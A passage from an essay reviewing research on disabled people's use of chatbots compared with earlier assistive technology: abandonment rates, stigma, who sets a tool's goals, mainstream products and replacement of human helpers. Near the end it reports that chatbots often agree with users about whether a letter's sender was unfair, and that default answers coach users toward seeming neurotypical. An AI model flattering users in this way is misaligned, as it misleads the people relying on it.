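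A later survey of American college students gave a similar rate, about 28%. Riemer-Reiss and Wacker (1999), in *Assistive Technology Use and Abandonment among College Students with Disabilities*, interviewed 53 students by phone, who reported using 134 devices and abandoning 51. The 134 seem to be only the devices still in use, since the students reported, for example, using four wheelchairs and abandoning six. If so, they had abandoned 51 of 185 devices, not 51 of 134, which would be 38%. Only a fifth of the students contacted took part, so the close match with the 1993 rate may be luck. Surveys in Italy and Brazil have since found somewhat lower rates, a little under a fifth.

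Abandonment rates also vary widely between devices. Barak Ventura, Hamilton-Fletcher and Rizzo (2026), in *From abandonment to adoption*, cite a 2018 study in which people had abandoned 17% of low-vision aids, such as magnifiers, after three months. They put the rate for hearing aids as high as 78% and call it contemporary, but Petrie and colleagues take the same figure from 1990s publications, and hearing aids have changed a good deal since.

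The four factors from 1993 give mixed predictions about whether people will give up chatbots. People usually choose a chatbot themselves, so a specialist rarely chooses for them without considering their opinion, which should make them less likely to give it up. Universities and employers come closest to making that choice when they approve a single tool, but few of the disabled students surveyed at Sheffield used the approved one. However, chatbots are among the easiest assistive tools to obtain, which should make people more likely to give them up.

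Changing needs may be less of a problem with a chatbot than with a device. Petrie and colleagues point out that needs can fluctuate, as when a dyslexic person's spelling gets worse with tiredness, and that people often abandon devices they can't easily adjust. A chatbot user can ask for something different, as Max did the day after a migraine, when he wanted an explanation he could manage.

Poor performance is also a reason to give up a chatbot, but only if the user notices it. Somebody whose wheelchair pulls to one side notices within minutes. Daisy had no such warning when an app misdescribed her raincoat, because the wrong description was as fluent as a correct one. A blind person could therefore keep relying on a tool they would drop if they knew how often it was wrong.

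Nobody seems to have measured how many disabled people abandon chatbots. Barak Ventura and colleagues found little research even on apps for blind people, and describe many claims about AI and abandonment as "currently inferential". They mention anecdotal evidence that people give up apps at least as often as hearing aids, but the two papers they cite are about apps in general and apps for lifestyle and mental health. They recommend recording how many new users are still using a tool after 30, 90 and 365 days.

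Even then, researchers would have to decide what counts as stopping. Barak Ventura and colleagues define abandonment as not using a device, or replacing it with a different type of device. Under this definition, someone who switches from ChatGPT to Claude hasn't abandoned anything. Someone who uses a chatbot only when their illness flares up might appear to have abandoned it if researchers checked during a good month. People who put a hearing aid in a drawer have usually decided to stop using it, but someone who stops using a free chatbot can easily return to it at any time.

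People can also have good reasons to stop using assistive technology. For *Employment-Related Assistive Technology Needs in Autistic Adults*, Zhou, Richard and colleagues (2025) surveyed 501 autistic adults in the United States, of whom 99 gave a clear reason for giving up some assistive technology. Fifty-seven found the technology unhelpful, distracting, complicated or uncomfortable. The other 42 had learned to do without it or wanted to. One now trusted themselves "to stay on track without relying on software". Max, who worried about depending on chatbots, might count giving them up as progress. Petrie and colleagues describe another good reason to stop: something better has come along. Blind people used to buy separate gadgets that announced the colour of their clothes, until phone apps replaced the gadgets.

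In *Minor Resistance*, Hsueh, Van Dusen and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that researchers shouldn't treat non-use as a sign that a device fits badly. They spent eight months at a Seattle charity that lends assistive devices to disabled people and their families, most of whom have low incomes and many of whom are immigrants or refugees. Most communication devices, for instance, assume that the user speaks English, so a family that speaks little English may choose not to use one in daily life. This could still be called a bad fit, but with the family's language rather than the person's impairment. Their main point also applies to chatbots, because a survey that recorded only whether people had stopped using them would group Sophia, who refuses generative AI on principle, with someone who couldn't get it to work.

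### Whether the tool marks its user

For *In the Shadow of Misperception* (2011), Shinohara and Wobbrock interviewed 20 disabled people, 14 of them blind or with low vision, about using their devices around others. A retired professor with failing sight used an iPhone and an iPad but wouldn't carry a white cane, because it "kind of marks you out as different". A salesman disliked hearing aids because he associated them with people's grandfathers. Small devices that looked like everyone else's attracted the least attention. One blind man didn't know that the earbuds supplied with his electronic braille notetaker were bright orange until a sighted friend told him they were awful.

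Most participants used their devices despite feeling self-conscious, because being able to do things mattered more to them. But they kept encountering two misconceptions. Some people thought a device removed the disability. For example, a friend of one woman with failing sight assumed she could live a normal life because she had a talking notetaker. Others thought a disabled person would be helpless without one.

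People in China described a stronger pressure. *I Choose Assistive Devices That Save My Face* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 26 people with visual, hearing or motor impairments or cerebral palsy. "Face" is the self-esteem that depends on how others see a person. Some participants with motor impairments preferred crutches to a wheelchair because crutches showed that they could still walk a little. A few used crutches until doctors warned that putting their weight on them could curve the spine. One man didn't switch to a wheelchair until he was 35.

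The difference between the two studies may have less to do with culture than it seems. Only one of the American participants had a motor impairment, so hardly any faced the choice between crutches and a wheelchair. Several had also refused to use a white cane when they were younger. Both studies show that people will use a worse tool, or none, to avoid being seen with a better one.

A chatbot does little to reveal that its user is disabled, because it runs on the same phone or laptop that everybody else uses. One of Zhou and colleagues' respondents would have used assistive technology more if it didn't "show my boss that I was clearly autistic". A chatbot might suit this person well, provided the boss can't read the conversations.

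Other people may notice that someone has used a chatbot only when the writing shows it, and they are then more likely to suspect laziness or cheating than a disability. One diarist's acquaintances thought using AI was unethical, and some students feared a misconduct case. A person accused of cheating may have to defend themselves by revealing the disability that the chatbot had helped them hide.

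Hiding the disability also has disadvantages. One of Shinohara and Wobbrock's participants refused a cane at school, but later found it one of the most empowering things she owned. She said that "a cane gives information to the world", so drivers wait a little longer before they honk. People reading a polished email get no such signal to be patient with the writer. They may also come to believe that the technology has removed the disability. One student in Pierrès and colleagues' interviews feared this, imagining that universities would point to chatbots and withdraw help.

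*When Disability Disclosure Travels* points out that using a visible device discloses a disability. With a chatbot, the disclosure goes to a company instead of to bystanders. Strangers who see a white cane learn that its owner is blind, but most will have forgotten by the next day. A chatbot with a memory feature may keep that fact for years and use it in answers that have nothing to do with sight.

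### Who decides what the tool is for

Researchers and clinicians have mostly decided what technology for neurodivergent people should do. According to Glazko and colleagues, Williams and Gilbert's review of wearable devices for autism found that only 10% met needs that autistic people had expressed, such as help with communication, planning or sensory overload. The other 90% were meant to make people behave more neurotypically.

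Research on ADHD has a similar slant. Tan, Jost and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Results of a Scoping Review on Assistive Technologies for Adults with ADHD*, searched three databases and selected 46 papers published between 2007 and 2025. Seventeen concerned therapy or education about ADHD, and 12 covered training in attention, memory or other mental skills, often through games. Only 10 described tools that help people with tasks. None of the 12 training papers reported user-centred design, in which designers work from what users need and want. Of the 10 papers on tools, only four reported it and only two tested whether the tool worked.

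The search may have exaggerated the emphasis on treatment. Its terms included "attention training" and "patient", and half the papers came from outside the two main computing and engineering collections, many of them from psychology and psychiatry journals. The papers also show what researchers build, which may be very different from what adults with ADHD use.

Many neurodivergent people find their own tools. In Zhou and colleagues' survey, 64% of the autistic adults regularly used assistive technology, but 87% of the whole sample had never had professional help getting or using it. Respondents mentioned noise-cancelling headphones, reminder apps, speech recognition and assistants such as Alexa and Siri, and one mentioned ChatGPT. Glazko and colleagues also describe research on autistic people who combine digital calendars and reminders with help from friends. People were therefore already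 choosing their own support before chatbots. Chatbots made it possible to use one tool for tasks as different as a legal letter and an awkward text message, even though nobody designed it for either.

People who set their own goals sometimes choose the same ones as the designers. One of Zhou and colleagues' respondents used a tool to get better at "mimicking normal social behavior and eye contact", and stopped after learning all they could from it. Critics of wearables object to this kind of goal, but the respondent was pleased with the result. About half of Giri and colleagues' interviewees also saw AI as a tool for masking. A person who chooses to mask has more control than a child whose therapist makes them wear a device that rewards eye contact, even if the resulting behavior looks the same.

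Chatbot users don't have complete control either, because companies choose how a chatbot answers when the user hasn't said what they want. The models Gupta and Buryi tested coached a user to act more normal unless instructed not to. The assumption that the user ought to seem neurotypical is much harder to notice in a chatbot's friendly advice than in a device sold to train eye contact.

### Mainstream products that help by accident

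Voice assistants are probably the closest precedent for chatbots. Companies sold them to everybody, and *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, drawing on research by Pradhan and colleagues (2018), says disabled people adopted them partly "by accident". A spoken command is more useful to someone who can't easily reach a light switch than to someone who just doesn't want to get up. Users in general also worried about the devices because they are always listening.

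Some mainstream products that disabled people use are accessible by design. Two of Shinohara and Wobbrock's blind and low-vision participants could use an iPhone because it had accessibility features. One blind participant thought all products should work this way, because "if someone's using an iPhone, and I'm using an iPhone, that's normal". He complained that his specialised braille notetaker cost six thousand dollars and lacked the latest kind of Wi-Fi. Another participant gave up the same type of notetaker for an ordinary laptop with a screen reader, because the notetaker's software didn't work with his employer's.

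Chatbots combine both patterns. They can rewrite a letter or break up a task, which helped disabled people even though nobody had planned it for them. But unplanned benefits tend to leave out needs that other customers don't have. Features that required deliberate work, such as text labels on ChatGPT's buttons, were still missing when Adnin and Das interviewed blind users in 2024.

People who depend on a company's product may also lose it. Microsoft discontinued Soundscape, a navigation app for blind people, despite strong support from its users, according to Barak Ventura and colleagues. Toyota invested nearly $300 million in a wearable device for blind people but cancelled it before release. Specialised products like these aren't necessarily more likely to last than mainstream ones, and a chatbot with many other customers may be less likely to be discontinued.

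Generative AI is more likely than earlier assistive technology to change while people are using it. A magnifier works the same way for years, whereas software changes whenever the company updates it. One of Zhou and colleagues' respondents gave up a tool because "the updates made it less user-friendly for my needs". That respondent could see what had changed, but when a company replaces the model behind a chatbot, the screen may look the same while the answers differ in length, tone or accuracy. Most of these changes are improvements, but an AAC user may have spent weeks finding instructions that produce the right tone, and a blind user may have learned which kinds of picture the old model got wrong. Both have to start again, and the blind user may not be able to tell that anything has changed.

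### Whether the tool replaces people

Much research on assistive technology treats independence as the aim. In 2018 Bennett, Brady and Branham proposed interdependence as another way of looking at it. Hsueh and colleagues summarise this view as people creating access through "relationships between people, [assistive technologies], and environments". For example, a blind person might have an app describe a picture, then ask a colleague about the one detail that matters. This arrangement should be judged by whether it works and whether everyone in it is treated well, and asking the colleague does not count as a failure to be independent.

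Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) devices can depend heavily on other people. *Telling tales* explains that specialists in the UK prescribe the equipment, but everyday use depends on support from relatives, teachers and care staff, who have little or no training. AAC users therefore tend to fall back on simpler methods, such as yes or no responses and paper boards. An ordinary chatbot needs much less support, which is an advantage for people who have nobody to provide it.

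Disabled people wanted to ask for less help long before chatbots existed. One of Shinohara and Wobbrock's participants, who had lost her sight five years earlier, worried about burdening her friends and family. When she asked a lot of questions, she felt that people stopped seeing her and saw "this disabled person asking questions". Alex had much the same reasons for taking his troubles to GPT, as he did not want to be a burden. Other participants had good reason to be wary of help because strangers who assumed they knew where a blind person was going had grabbed or pushed them.

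Earlier devices could also isolate people. One participant had to wear earphones at work so that her screen reader wouldn't annoy anyone. The screen reader let her do her job, but with earphones in she no longer overheard what was going on in her team, and felt "a little cut off".

Video services had already let strangers describe things to blind people, a job relatives used to do. Aira employs trained staff for this, and Be My Eyes connects blind people with sighted volunteers. Be My AI then took over some of the strangers' work. Each step made help easier to get and left users less indebted to others. But a human helper may be quicker to solve a problem the user hasn't asked about, such as a dark room. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* cites research showing that blind people increasingly use AI for tasks they once left to family, including ones that involve private images. This gives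 them more privacy from their relatives, though it may expose private information to a company.

Chatbots can do more of what a human helper does than most earlier devices could. A scanner can read out a harsh letter, but the listener still has to ask somebody whether the sender was being unfair. A chatbot will answer that too, and will often agree with the user. This use isn't completely new, and Glazko and colleagues cite studies in which people turned to much earlier chatbots for support without stigma. The new difficulty is that the friend or colleague the chatbot replaces was often the person who would have caught its mistakes.

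### What chatbots change

| Question | Familiar from earlier technology | New or much greater with chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Why do people stop? | Tools perform badly, needs change, or people find something better. | Fluent errors can keep people using a tool that performs badly. |
| Does the tool mark its user? | People avoid devices that make a disability visible. | A company stores the disclosure, while other people see only the prose. |
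| Who decides what it is for? | Many people choose their own tools, sometimes in order to seem more typical. | Users can set almost any purpose, but a company sets the default answers. |
| Can mainstream products serve by accident? | Voice assistants did, and companies have always been able to drop or alter a product. | Models change often, and the answers can change when nothing on the screen does. |
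| Does it replace people? | Disabled people have long wanted to ask for less help, and some devices isolated them. | It can replace a friend's opinion as well as a helper's eyes, and leave nobody to notice its errors. |
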